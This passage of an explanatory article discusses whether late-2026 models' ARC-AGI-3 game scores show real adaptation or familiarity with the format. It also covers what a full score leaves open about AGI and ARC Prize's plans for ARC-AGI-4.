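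Practice on the format could explain part of that change. Every ARC-AGI-3 game uses the same grid and draws on the same few actions, starts with an easy level and adds new mechanics later. A model trained on thousands of similar games would have learned to try each key once and to look for a new mechanic on the second level. Developers could copy the public games, and ARC Prize believes that models had already learned the format of its first two tests. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on the private Witness games than on ARC-AGI-3, as one would expect if practice had helped.

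However, some of the newest models from other companies still scored below 10%, even though those companies had the same public games and just as much time. This shows only that the format isn't easy to pick up by accident, because those companies may not have tried to train for it, and some of their scores may come from the standard harness. The older models that did well in Python-writing harnesses are better evidence because their developers had less time to train on the format, although the harnesses may have supplied some of the experience the models lacked.

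Some familiarity with the format is also fair. The people who tested the games had probably played other video games and knew that pressing a key usually moves something. Practice becomes a problem when a model has trained on so many games like the hidden ones that it no longer has to work out their rules, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether that has happened.

The replays give the best evidence of real adaptation. Astra's notes describe mechanisms particular to each game, and its solvers for the maze game grew as it met new kinds of enemy. A model that only recognized familiar games would have less need to build its rules step by step. These are selected examples, though, and ARC Prize hasn't shown how often the model's first theory was right.

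The leading models of late 2026 can probably learn short, rule-bound games that they haven't seen before, with less experience than most people need. It is much less certain how far this extends beyond games that look like ARC's. Testers could find out by giving the same models, with the same memory features, a hidden set of games with different controls, screens and kinds of goal. If scores fell sharply while people did about as well as before, the likely reason would be that the models had practiced on ARC's format.

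### What a full score leaves open

ARC Prize said when it launched the games that saturating them would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's result. The foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It calls Astra a step-change in ability and meaningful progress toward generalization, but notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals.

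A player in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't know the goal at first, but can tell it has reached the goal when the next level appears. In real work, people often get no such signal, for example when they are asked to improve a school or a scientific theory. The same action may also work one day and fail the next, so they can't rely on a model of the rules just because it fits everything they have seen so far.

Chollet has proposed a different sign of AGI, which ARC Prize quoted in its 2025 results. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, the important question after models pass a test is how much effort it takes to write another that people can pass and models can't.

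The foundation hopes to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize had said in September that it was also looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Such tasks will be harder to score than games, because a program can easily check whether a player has finished a level but not whether an idea is new and worth having.
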